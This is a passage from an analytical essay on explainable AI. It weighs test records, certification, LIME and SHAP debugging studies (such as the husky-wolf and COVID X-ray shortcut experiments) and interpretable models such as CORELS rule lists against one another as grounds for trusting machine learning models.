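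Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a model's reasoning matches our own idea of good reasoning, as when patients trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, like trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. In these terms, the first premise is that extrinsic trust is not enough.

### One prediction and a whole model

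Trust in a single prediction can differ greatly from trust in the whole model. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about patients, and is right for 90% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size. Overall it is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. But a doctor who knows its accuracy in each group can accept its answers for the first group, reverse them for the second, and be right 90% of the time.

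Jacovi and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones. They say an explanation reveals the pattern, but a list of the reasons for each prediction would not, because the doctor needs to know how often the model was right in each group, and that requires checking its predictions against the correct answers. The example supports more detailed testing at least as well as it supports explanation. Jacovi and colleagues themselves note that calibrated probabilities, which are confidence figures adjusted to match how often a model is right, can have the same effect.

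A model's overall record shows what would happen if a hospital followed the model's predictions for every patient. To make a decision about one patient, the hospital needs the model's record on similar patients, and someone has to decide which patients count as similar. An explanation can help with that choice because it suggests which of the patient's characteristics affect the model's prediction.

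### A bad model with a good explanation, and the reverse

The lender in the earlier example could explain an approval with the anchor "high income and no missed payments". This is faithful to the model, and any loan officer would find it sensible. If a recession then hits the industries in which most of the high earners work, and 30% of the approved borrowers default, the anchor stays the same because the model has not changed. A loan officer who trusts the model because of the anchor will still expect approved borrowers to repay, and that trust is unwarranted.

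The result is different if the fault lies in the model's reasons. If the developers replaced the model with one that used the application number, the number would appear in the explanations, and the officer would rightly stop trusting the model. Explanations can therefore support warranted trust, but only with respect to faults that appear among the model's reasons and that the reader recognises as bad reasons. Jacovi and colleagues accept that people who have no idea what good reasoning looks like in a field gain no intrinsic trust from an explanation, however simple the model is. Explanations can also produce trust without being informative. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations produced about as much trust as genuine ones.

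For the opposite case, suppose a neural network reads eye scans for signs of disease. Twenty hospitals that had no part in its training test it on 50,000 new patients, and it makes fewer mistakes than the specialists at every one. Nobody can say which patterns in the scans it uses. But if the network were worse, its results would have been worse and the doctors would trust it less, so their trust is warranted even without an explanation.

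This case refutes the first premise in the absolute form that the strong reading needs. A defender can reply that the doctors would be even better off with an explanation. That may be true, but it supports only the weak reading, on which explanation helps.

### The case that a good record is enough

Medicine has many reliable treatments that nobody could explain. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have also used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials established that these drugs worked. London argues that medical knowledge of causes is so incomplete that careful testing is often more reliable than the theories meant to explain the results.

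Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible, because the accepted theory of the disease implied that this would prevent its return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. London concludes that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths. This conclusion depends on the third premise, that simple models are less accurate. Where a simple model is at least as accurate, London's argument gives no reason to choose the black box.

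London doesn't think a high test score is enough, however. London proposes that regulators limit each system to the specific tasks for which its accuracy has been established, as they approve drugs for particular conditions. Developers would test the system on data from varied settings and then compare it with current practice in trials that measure results important to patients. Few people would deny that such a record gives them grounds for trust, but it provides far more evidence than the accuracy figure that Ribeiro and colleagues found insufficient.

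Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, offer a more general theory, developed for computer simulations. They ask how scientists can be justified in believing the results of a simulation that may have too many steps for anyone to check them all. Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes the next cup more likely to be good, while a lucky cup from an unreliable machine does not.

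Goldman's theory does not require the believer to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists should be able to show it, and they describe four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation: checking that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and that its results match measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis: checking whether different models of the same system give the same result.
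- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself.

Each source must in turn be reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

Durán later extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medical AI, arguing that reliability gives people reasons to trust a system's results even when the system is not transparent. But the four sources are weaker for machine learning than for simulations. A climate simulation starts from the equations of physics, so a programmer can check whether the code solves them. A trained network has no such equations, and checking the code shows only that the training procedure ran as intended. Robustness analysis is also weaker, because ten different models trained on the same hospital's records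 may agree because they all learned the same quirk of those records. A history of success takes time to build up, and developers often replace a model before it has one. The case for a model's reliability therefore depends mostly on validation, which means testing.

Koskinen raises a different doubt in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, about whether accounts like this one fit how trust works among scientists. Researchers rely on results they can't check because they rely on the colleagues who produced them. A reliable instrument can be part of such a relationship, but researchers can't hold it responsible for its mistakes.

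*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri 2021) summarises a paper in which the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions the demand for interpretability itself. Krishnan argues first that the term is too vague to be a requirement. People who ask for an understandable model may want to understand the prediction, the model's inner workings, or the justification for the prediction. A causal account of how a network reached its output need not justify the output, just as a description of someone's neurons firing would not justify that person's answer to a question. Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or reliability, which they may be able to get in other ways. A bank that wants to know whether its model wrongly refuses more women than men, for example, can compare the error rates directly.

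The complaint about vagueness is weaker against particular methods than against the general demand. An anchor's precision and coverage have exact definitions, even if it is unclear whether knowing them counts as understanding the model. The second argument is stronger, but its force depends on whether another way exists in each case. Krishnan accepts that the paper's case for abandoning interpretability is not decisive, and Pedeferri still considers explanation important, partly because people have a right to know how others assess them.

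### Are machines held to a higher standard than people?

Human experts' reasoning is also hard to inspect. A doctor's judgement draws on years of experience that the doctor could not fully describe, and the reasons people give for their decisions are often rationalisations after the fact. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, and worry that people demand unrealistic transparency from machines because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are.

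Psychologists have found signs of such a double standard. In three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), people seemed to demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), a report for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. These findings suggest where the double standard comes from, but they do not show that it is unjustified, since people can hold a reasonable view for a bad reason.

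In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks Zerilli and colleagues' argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, people are mistaken to want opaque AI to be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, also defends a double standard and describes two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet the higher standard.

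There are good reasons to doubt Hill's second premise. One judge's odd prejudice affects the defendants in one courtroom, but a fault in a model that every court uses affects every courtroom in the same way. People also have long experience of human error. Hospitals, for example, plan for tired doctors missing things, but a model that outperforms doctors on average may fail on a case that any doctor would find easy. Finally, if judges and doctors are too opaque, the right response could be to ask more of them rather than less of machines.

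The comparison does count against one version of the demand for explanation. When a judge gives written reasons for a ruling, lawyers can argue about whether those reasons justify it, and a higher court may overturn it. The reasons do not describe what went on in the judge's brain. A LIME explanation is closer to such a description, because it shows which parts of the input changed the output but not whether they should have. Anyone who wants machines to meet the standard for judges should therefore ask for a justification, which a list of feature weights does not provide.

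### Three gaps in a record

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it could get in the way of making sure a model works beyond the data it came from, or of helping doctors make good decisions with machines. We can therefore test the first premise in practice by asking where a record falls short and whether an explanation would make up for it. Jacovi and colleagues say that a test justifies trust only under three conditions, each of which can fail: the data are representative, the world has not changed much since they were collected, and the measure of success matches the contract.

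The most familiar failure of testing is that the test data differ from the cases the model handles in use. A model that relied on patients' identification numbers, as in the dataset that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, would pass a test on more records from the same source, but a local explanation would reveal this reliance. Explanations can miss other problems. If a hospital buys a new scanner that makes every image slightly brighter, the explanations may still point to the right part of the body while the predictions get worse. In neither case do the explanations show how much accuracy the hospital will lose. To find out, it has to test the model on its own patients and keep checking as conditions change. Explanations can help it decide what to test, and later research on finding faults has used them this way.

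Records also contain little information about rare cases. Suppose one patient in 200 has a certain disease, and developers test a model on 2,000 patients chosen at random. About ten of them will have the disease. Even if the model gets all ten right, its true error rate for such patients could be as high as 26%, because a model that bad would still get ten in a row right about 5% of the time. In general, if a model makes no mistakes in n independent cases, the highest error rate p that remains plausible at this level satisfies

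$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ when } n \text{ is large.}$$

To bring p down to 1%, the developers need about 300 patients with the disease and no mistakes. With random sampling, that means testing about 60,000 people. The developers could instead look specifically for patients with the disease and test only 300. Jacovi and colleagues recommend specialised test sets because developers control which cases go into them.

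Local explanations are most useful when nobody can collect 300 cases. Suppose a model predicts kidney failure for a patient with a very rare disorder, and the explanation shows that the prediction depends almost entirely on one blood measurement. The doctor knows that the disorder raises this measurement for an unrelated reason, so can disregard the prediction. The doctor could not have discovered this problem from earlier patients' records if none of those patients were like this one. But the explanation has to be faithful for an unusual input, where LIME's samples may be sparse. Afroogh and colleagues add that explanation models tend to be less accurate near a model's decision boundary, where cases are least obvious and people would most want help.

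The warning is also useless if nobody can act on it. Blackman and a co-author review the arguments about medical AI and find a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. When a doctor makes the final decision, the doctor's knowledge of the patient provides some protection, even without an explanation.

The third gap arises when developers measure the wrong thing. In a well-known example, a model trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. They were, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. London argues that the model was not biased if the aim was to predict deaths under usual care. It would be dangerous only if a hospital used it for a different purpose, such as deciding who could safely go home. Testing it on a million more records would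 not expose the danger, because its predictions of death would still be accurate. An explanation showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk might well make a doctor suspicious, but it would not reveal what the risk would be without intensive care. To find out, the hospital needs different data and a test of the decision it wants to make.

The first premise is therefore right about accuracy on held-out cases from the same source, but much weaker against records of the kind London describes. Better testing can deal with most of the problem of changed conditions, and with the problem of the wrong target once someone has noticed it. Explanations help people notice such problems, but they can replace missing tests only when cases are too rare or new to have a record and the reader knows enough to judge the reasons.

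### Certification in place of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues would go further and end the practice of offering end users post-hoc explanations as a basis for trust. Expert panels in each field would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify how well it performs under documented conditions. The system would keep audit records, and other qualified experts could challenge the results. Ordinary people would benefit through a chain of trust, as patients do when they take a prescription because they trust their doctor and pharmacist.

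The proposal is narrower than the title *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests. Afroogh and colleagues object to post-hoc explanation of complex systems, especially deep neural networks and large language models, when it is used to win or adjust the trust of end users, who include doctors and other specialists as well as the public. They do not reject interpretable models, and they say that people could prefer simple models where these perform adequately. They would also keep research on how networks work inside and tools such as LIME and SHAP for developers who are debugging a model, but they would call this work "model-centered interpretability" and stop presenting its results to users as explanations of real-world events.

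Their evidence that explanations fail to produce well-judged trust is less one-sided than the proposal implies. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, the survey of user studies, calls the findings on explainability and trust "mixed or inconclusive". Even if explanations did fail, that would not show that certification succeeds, which depends on what the experts can check.

The proposal includes two kinds of verification. Experts might check each output before anyone acts on it, or certify the system and let people use its outputs without further checks. Checking each output works well when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, a chemist can make a compound that a model proposes and see whether it has the right properties. But if a model predicts that a patient will have a heart attack within five years, the only direct check is to wait. Certifying the system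 avoids the wait for each new patient, but it depends on a record, so all three gaps apply to it too.

Afroogh and colleagues support the proposal with the example of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). People have used it safely for decades, although scientists do not fully understand how it works, because clinical testing showed that it is effective. The example is good evidence that people can reasonably depend on something without knowing how it works, but it is less helpful for deciding how much testing a model needs.

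One reason is that a tablet made next year will contain the same substance as the tablets in the trials, whereas a company can retrain its model every month, and each version is in effect a new drug. Even if the company leaves the model alone, hospitals change their equipment, record-keeping and treatments much faster than human bodies change. Drug trials also measure what patients care about, such as whether the pain goes away, while developers often test a model only against labels in old records. The analogy therefore supports using black boxes that have been through something like a clinical trial and continued monitoring, as London also recommends, but not models that have only a good test score.

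Doctors also know more about acetaminophen than the example suggests. An overdose can destroy the liver because the body turns part of the drug into a toxic by-product faster than it can dispose of it. This knowledge led to the standard antidote and helps doctors recognise patients for whom an ordinary dose may be risky, so partial knowledge of a mechanism made the drug safer than trials alone could have. But this is knowledge of what happens inside the body. The closest equivalent for a neural network is the research on internals that Afroogh and colleagues want to keep, so the example gives little support to explanations computed from inputs and outputs.

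Afroogh and colleagues reject the compromise of keeping the explanations and having experts check them too. They argue that an expert's approval cannot make an unfaithful explanation faithful and would only give misinformation more authority. This is a fair objection to a surrogate whose errors nobody has measured, but it doesn't apply to every model-agnostic explanation. Experts can confirm a counterfactual by running the model on it, and they can estimate an anchor's precision on new cases. These checks show only that the explanation is true of the model, so the experts would still have to test whether the model is right.

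Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has risks. Experts share the biases of their disciplines, review panels could delay useful systems, people without access to certified experts might be left out, and powerful interests could gain control of the professional gatekeepers. Regulators could reduce this last risk by letting outsiders run a certified model themselves. A patients' group could then repeat the certifier's tests on different cases, or look for pairs of inputs that differ only in a patient's race and lead to different decisions. The group would need suitable test cases and access to the model's inputs and outputs, but the company would not have to reveal how the model works.

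## Explanations as a way to find faults

The second premise of the argument is that knowing why a model makes its predictions provides information that test accuracy does not. This is most plausible for developers looking for faults, because they know where their data came from, can check a suspicion by running the model again, and can retrain the model when they find a problem.

People need help finding faults that raise a model's score on its own test data. One such fault is data leakage, in which the training and test data contain information that will be missing when people use the model. In one medical dataset, for example, the patient identification number gave away the outcome. Another is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the collected data but has nothing to do with the task. If a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest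 patients, a model can learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease, which researchers call a shortcut.

### The LIME experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues found a fault of this kind in a classifier trained on a well-known collection of messages from internet discussion groups. The classifier had to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94.0% of the test messages right. LIME's explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. When the researchers removed the message headers, the classifier used the names of people who posted often.

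The researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject to test how the classifier would do outside its original dataset. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading features by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned very little about religion. A developer who compared only the test scores would have chosen it anyway.

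Ribeiro and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which classifier would do better in the real world. Each worker saw explanations from both classifiers for six messages, with at most six words per explanation. The experiment had four versions with 100 workers each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The messages were either picked at random or chosen to cover many influential words with little repetition. Workers usually picked the better classifier in all four versions, and they did best with LIME and the chosen messages.

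No group saw the messages and predictions without explanations, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations contributed. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection without noticing the problem. But their own workers had the easier task of choosing between two classifiers, and would have been right half the time by guessing.

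A second experiment asked workers to repair the original classifier. Ten workers each saw ten messages, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker, showed each new version to five more people, and repeated the step, producing 250 classifiers by the third round. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. When the program chose the messages, workers deleted about 200 words along each chain of retrained classifiers, and accuracy on the web pages rose although none of the workers knew that the pages existed. This is better evidence for the premise than the first experiment, because a developer could have learned from a low score on the web pages that something was wrong, but not which words to remove.

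The paper also reports experiments with simulated users, which are programs that follow a fixed rule. In one, the researchers labeled a random quarter of the words in product reviews untrustworthy, and the program had to use the explanations to identify the predictions that depended on those words. Its score, from 0 to 100, fell when it trusted predictions that depended on them or distrusted predictions that did not. The program scored between 92 and 97 with LIME, between 45 and 58 with the word-deletion method, and about 14 with random explanations.

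In another simulation, the researchers added ten artificial words that correlated with the right answer in the training and validation data but not in the final test. They trained pairs of models whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points and whose final accuracy differed by at least 5 points. The program picked the better model more often with LIME than with the word-deletion method. These results show that LIME's explanations contained the necessary information, but not that people would use it. The program recognised every bad word that appeared in an explanation, which is the hardest part of the job for a person.

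In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. As they intended, the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. It had misclassified two of the ten, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions after seeing explanations.

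| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but almost half of the students had already thought of the background after seeing ten photographs. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Every student judged a bad classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would have made them suspicious of a good one.

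The most important limitation is that the researchers knew about the faults in advance. They planted the snow and the artificial words, and they chose the discussion-group messages because of their known problems. A person could also see and name each fault. A developer with a new model doesn't know whether it has a fault, what the fault would look like or which inputs would reveal it.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

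In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 images in the negative collection came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell positive images from negative ones.

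The networks first showed a problem when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, where they lost half of their predictive performance. To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps, which colour each part of an image according to its attribution. The maps often highlighted the edges of the image, arrows that someone had added, and the markers radiographers use to label a patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

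The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive image's odds more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more.

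DeGrave and colleagues calculated the heat maps from the network's gradients, so the maps were not model-agnostic. The marker swap was model-agnostic because it used only the network's inputs and outputs. It resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that the researchers chose the change themselves rather than having a program search for it. The test revealed a fault, the heat maps suggested what it was, and the swap confirmed it.

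The fault could have mattered outside the laboratory. Imaging Technology News reported evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models, though possibly only for research.

Other X-ray research shows that heat maps can miss faults. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) found that a network can use an image's overall contrast and sharpness as a shortcut. These are properties of the whole picture, so a map has no particular region to highlight. LIME has the same difficulty with sepia photographs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a network by Bassi and Attux whose heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important. The maps would have reassured a developer who looked only at them, but tests still found a bias from the database.

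*Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) uses Shapley values and error analysis to show that a model predicting credit card default from tabular data relied too heavily on each customer's latest repayment status. The paper still recommends explanation for understanding a model, and testing and debugging for building trust in it.

### Faults that nobody suspects

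LIME and Kernel SHAP can find a visible fault when researchers know where to look. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a dataset onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images learned the backgrounds so well that it classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly when no animal was present. LIME and Kernel SHAP both gave the background heavy weight, as did most methods that use a network's internals. But when the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the explanations of those images looked much the same as they did with the right labels.

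The same paper reports a study in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a classifier of dog breeds, using heat maps based on gradients. They rated whether the company should sell it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a classifier that relied on the background was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended the classifier. Participants clearly rejected a classifier trained on mislabelled images, mainly because its predictions were wrong.

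Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which the user does not suspect a particular fault. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and recruited 200 people to rate models on the same five-point scale. They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Without explanations, the median rating of a faulty model was 4. With each of three kinds of explanation, it was 3 among participants who had received no warning. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV, which measures a network's reliance on a concept that the user chooses, lowered it to 2.

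Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods worked for people who had not been warned. The ratings suggest that the explanations made people less enthusiastic about faulty models but didn't lead them to reject those models. One of the three methods also lowered the median rating of sound models from 4 to 3.

All three methods use a network's internals, so the study does not test LIME or SHAP directly, but one of the difficulties also applies to them. LIME cannot give weight to a hospital tag that is not in the image. If one image in 100 has the tag, a developer who inspects 20 random images has an 18% chance of seeing it. The program that chose messages in the LIME experiments was meant to reduce this problem, but Ribeiro and colleagues left the equivalent for images to future work.

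*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) qualifies the other 2022 result on unknown faults. It introduced a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the fault is unknown, and concluded that some may be effective. But some shortcuts would be hard for a person to recognise even in a perfect heat map. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that networks can identify a person's sex or race from a brain scan, while clinicians generally cannot see the features involved. The paper therefore proposes comparing many maps statistically instead of inspecting them by eye.

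Explanations can also raise false alarms. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They trained other networks with the watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so that it carried no information. Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average weight for both sets of networks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this weight, but the difference in training explained only 2% to 3%. The maps looked similar to the output of an edge detector that did not use the network.

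A developer who sees a highlighted watermark therefore has little reason to conclude that the network relies on it. All five methods that Clark and colleagues tested use the network's internals. They did not test LIME, which might do better because it measures what happens when it greys out a patch.

### How data scientists read the plots

Even a correct explanation is of little use to someone who misreads it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted incomes. Five used SHAP, and six used the plots of an interpretable model. The researchers had planted typical faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values, so the model predicted unusually high incomes for people aged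 38.

Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd about age. Only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues the researchers were looking for, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. After running checks on the data, one participant wrote, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" SHAP and the data agreed because the model had learned the false ages.

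Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation meant, and 1.9% could do so for a global one. In some versions of the survey, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but it had no clear effect on their willingness to deploy it. People with more experience were more cautious, so training might help. People who used SHAP read the plots less accurately than those who used the interpretable model.

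### Debugging tools in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still rely heavily on planted faults. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings so that a model would use them to recognise emotions. The explanations located the coughs well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study suggests that the explanations would also expose a fault like this that nobody knew about. But in its example, the explanation also gave some weight to a cough when the model had trained on the original recordings, so a developer would still need to judge how much weight is too much.

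*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) automates part of that judgement for models that use both images and text. Its method measures how much each prediction depends on the image, the text and their interaction, and flags predictions with an unusual pattern. It flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. The results are good, but each test group had at most 15 inputs, and the reference cases included examples of the planted shortcuts.

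Studies with real users remain small. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), six computer science students marked spurious concepts in models that base their predictions on recognisable concepts. The students knew they were looking for spurious concepts.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that inspection by people does not scale. It instead automatically searches a network's internals for features that the network relies on to recognize an object but that rarely occur with that object in unbiased data. In a widely used image classifier, the search found that the network associated graffiti with freight cars and bird feeders with hummingbirds. Nobody had planted these shortcuts, but earlier research had already found them. The method needs full access to the network, so it supports using explanations for debugging, but not model-agnostic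 explanation.

### Cheaper checks

Developers can find many of these faults without explanations. Testing on the new web pages exposed the fault in the discussion-group classifier, and testing on the Spanish X-rays exposed the one in the COVID-19 networks. When Clark and colleagues tested their network on images in which the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, the probability that it rated a random dog image as more likely to show a dog than a random cat image fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The heat maps barely distinguished this network from one for which the watermark had not been a useful clue in training.

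Developers can sometimes test for a suspected shortcut with existing data. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, which is a treatment and not a sign of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers perform worse when researchers exclude X-rays that show drains. *UNMASK* (2026) applies a similar idea to text, checking whether a model is wrong unusually often when a suspicious word suggests the wrong answer. For the discussion-group classifier, developers would count how many messages about Christianity that contain "Posting" are misclassified, but only about two in every thousand training messages were of this kind. When a shortcut almost always gives the right answer, developers may have to create the missing cases, for example by adding the word to other messages. *UNMASK* also generates altered texts after the first check.

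Some leakage does not involve the features a model uses. If the same patients appear in both the training and test data, the test score will be too high even if every explanation looks sensible. *LeakageDetector* (2025) looks for such overlaps by analysing the code that prepares the data, where the mistake occurs.

Developers often skip even basic checks. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* examined 23 studies of COVID-19 diagnosis from scans and X-rays and found that only seven had tested their models on data from an independent source. Only one of the 11 chest X-ray studies had done so. Much of the trouble with these models therefore came from missing tests, and requiring tests on outside data would have addressed it more directly than requiring explanations.

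Outside data for testing a model may be expensive or unavailable, and a lower score does not identify the cause. The outside data can also contain the same shortcut as the training data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray in new hospitals as well as in the original ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues called explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals.

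This is the best argument for using explanations in debugging, but it does not favour explanations that people only look at. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of an accurate model describes only the model. Establishing whether a feature reflects how the world works requires outside evidence. In the X-ray case, nothing in the heat maps identified the side markers as a shortcut. The researchers knew that a letter on an X-ray has nothing to do with a lung infection, and they still had to swap the markers to confirm that the network depended on them. The second premise therefore holds for developers in a limited form. An explanation can suggest a fault they would not have thought to test for, provided they know enough to recognise it and then run the test.

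## Interpretable models as the alternative

Developers who can read a model have less need for a separate procedure to explain it. The argument for model-agnostic explanation therefore depends on its third premise, that using only interpretable models sacrifices too much. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects this premise for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, arguing that separate explanations are unreliable and that the black boxes they describe are rarely necessary.

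### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin treats an explanation of a black box as a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. A second model that reproduced all of it could replace the black box, so one that cannot replace it must be wrong on some inputs. For example, an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. Rudin made this argument before Afroogh and colleagues, whose dilemma is based on the same reasoning.

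An explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in Rudin's datasets. A surrogate model built to explain it could match many of its predictions by using race. A defendant would then read that race was the reason for the prediction, although the original model never received race as an input.

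The argument is sound for a surrogate for the whole model, but many explanations have a smaller scope. In the loan example, the anchor "low income" is correct for every applicant it covers, although it doesn't describe how the model treats high earners. Approximations can also help people who know they are approximations. A developer who learns that a model's predictions generally rise with the application number has found a serious fault, even if the trend has exceptions. Rudin accepts that many of these methods compute useful trends or "summary statistics", and would like people to call them that instead of explanations.

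Rudin also claims that people who cannot trust an explanation cannot trust the black box either. This does not follow, since clinical trials of the kind London describes could justify trust in a model that nobody has explained.

Rudin's practical objections are harder to answer. COMPAS, the secret score that American courts have used, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Judges must also combine the score with facts it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know COMPAS omits this. If the model were short and published, they could see immediately which facts it left out.

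### Rearrest and pneumonia

Rudin's main example of such a model has three rules. A program called CORELS found them in records from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is:

- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences
- of any age, with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

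$$\frac{\text{number of errors}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

where n is the number of training cases and λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

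On these data, the three rules wrongly predict an arrest, and wrongly predict no arrest, about as often as COMPAS does. This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence about complex models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if its maker published it. Rudin also cites two comparisons with standard machine learning methods, which bear more directly on the premise. In both, interpretable models were about as accurate as the standard methods for many types of crime and definitions of rearrest, possibly because a person's age and record contain so little information about future arrests that a simple model can use all of it.

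Some readable models produce a probability instead of a yes or no. Rudin describes a five-item score sheet that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. A 20-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, which the sheet converts into a risk of 73.1%. A 30-year-old with the same record gets only the point for the arrests, for a risk of 50%. A judge can repeat this calculation in seconds and see how much age contributed.

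Additive models keep more detail. They add up a separate curve for each feature and often include terms for a few pairs of features. Following the pattern in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), a lender's model might add up three terms:

$$\text{score}=g(\text{age})+h(\text{income})+k(\text{debt},\text{savings})$$

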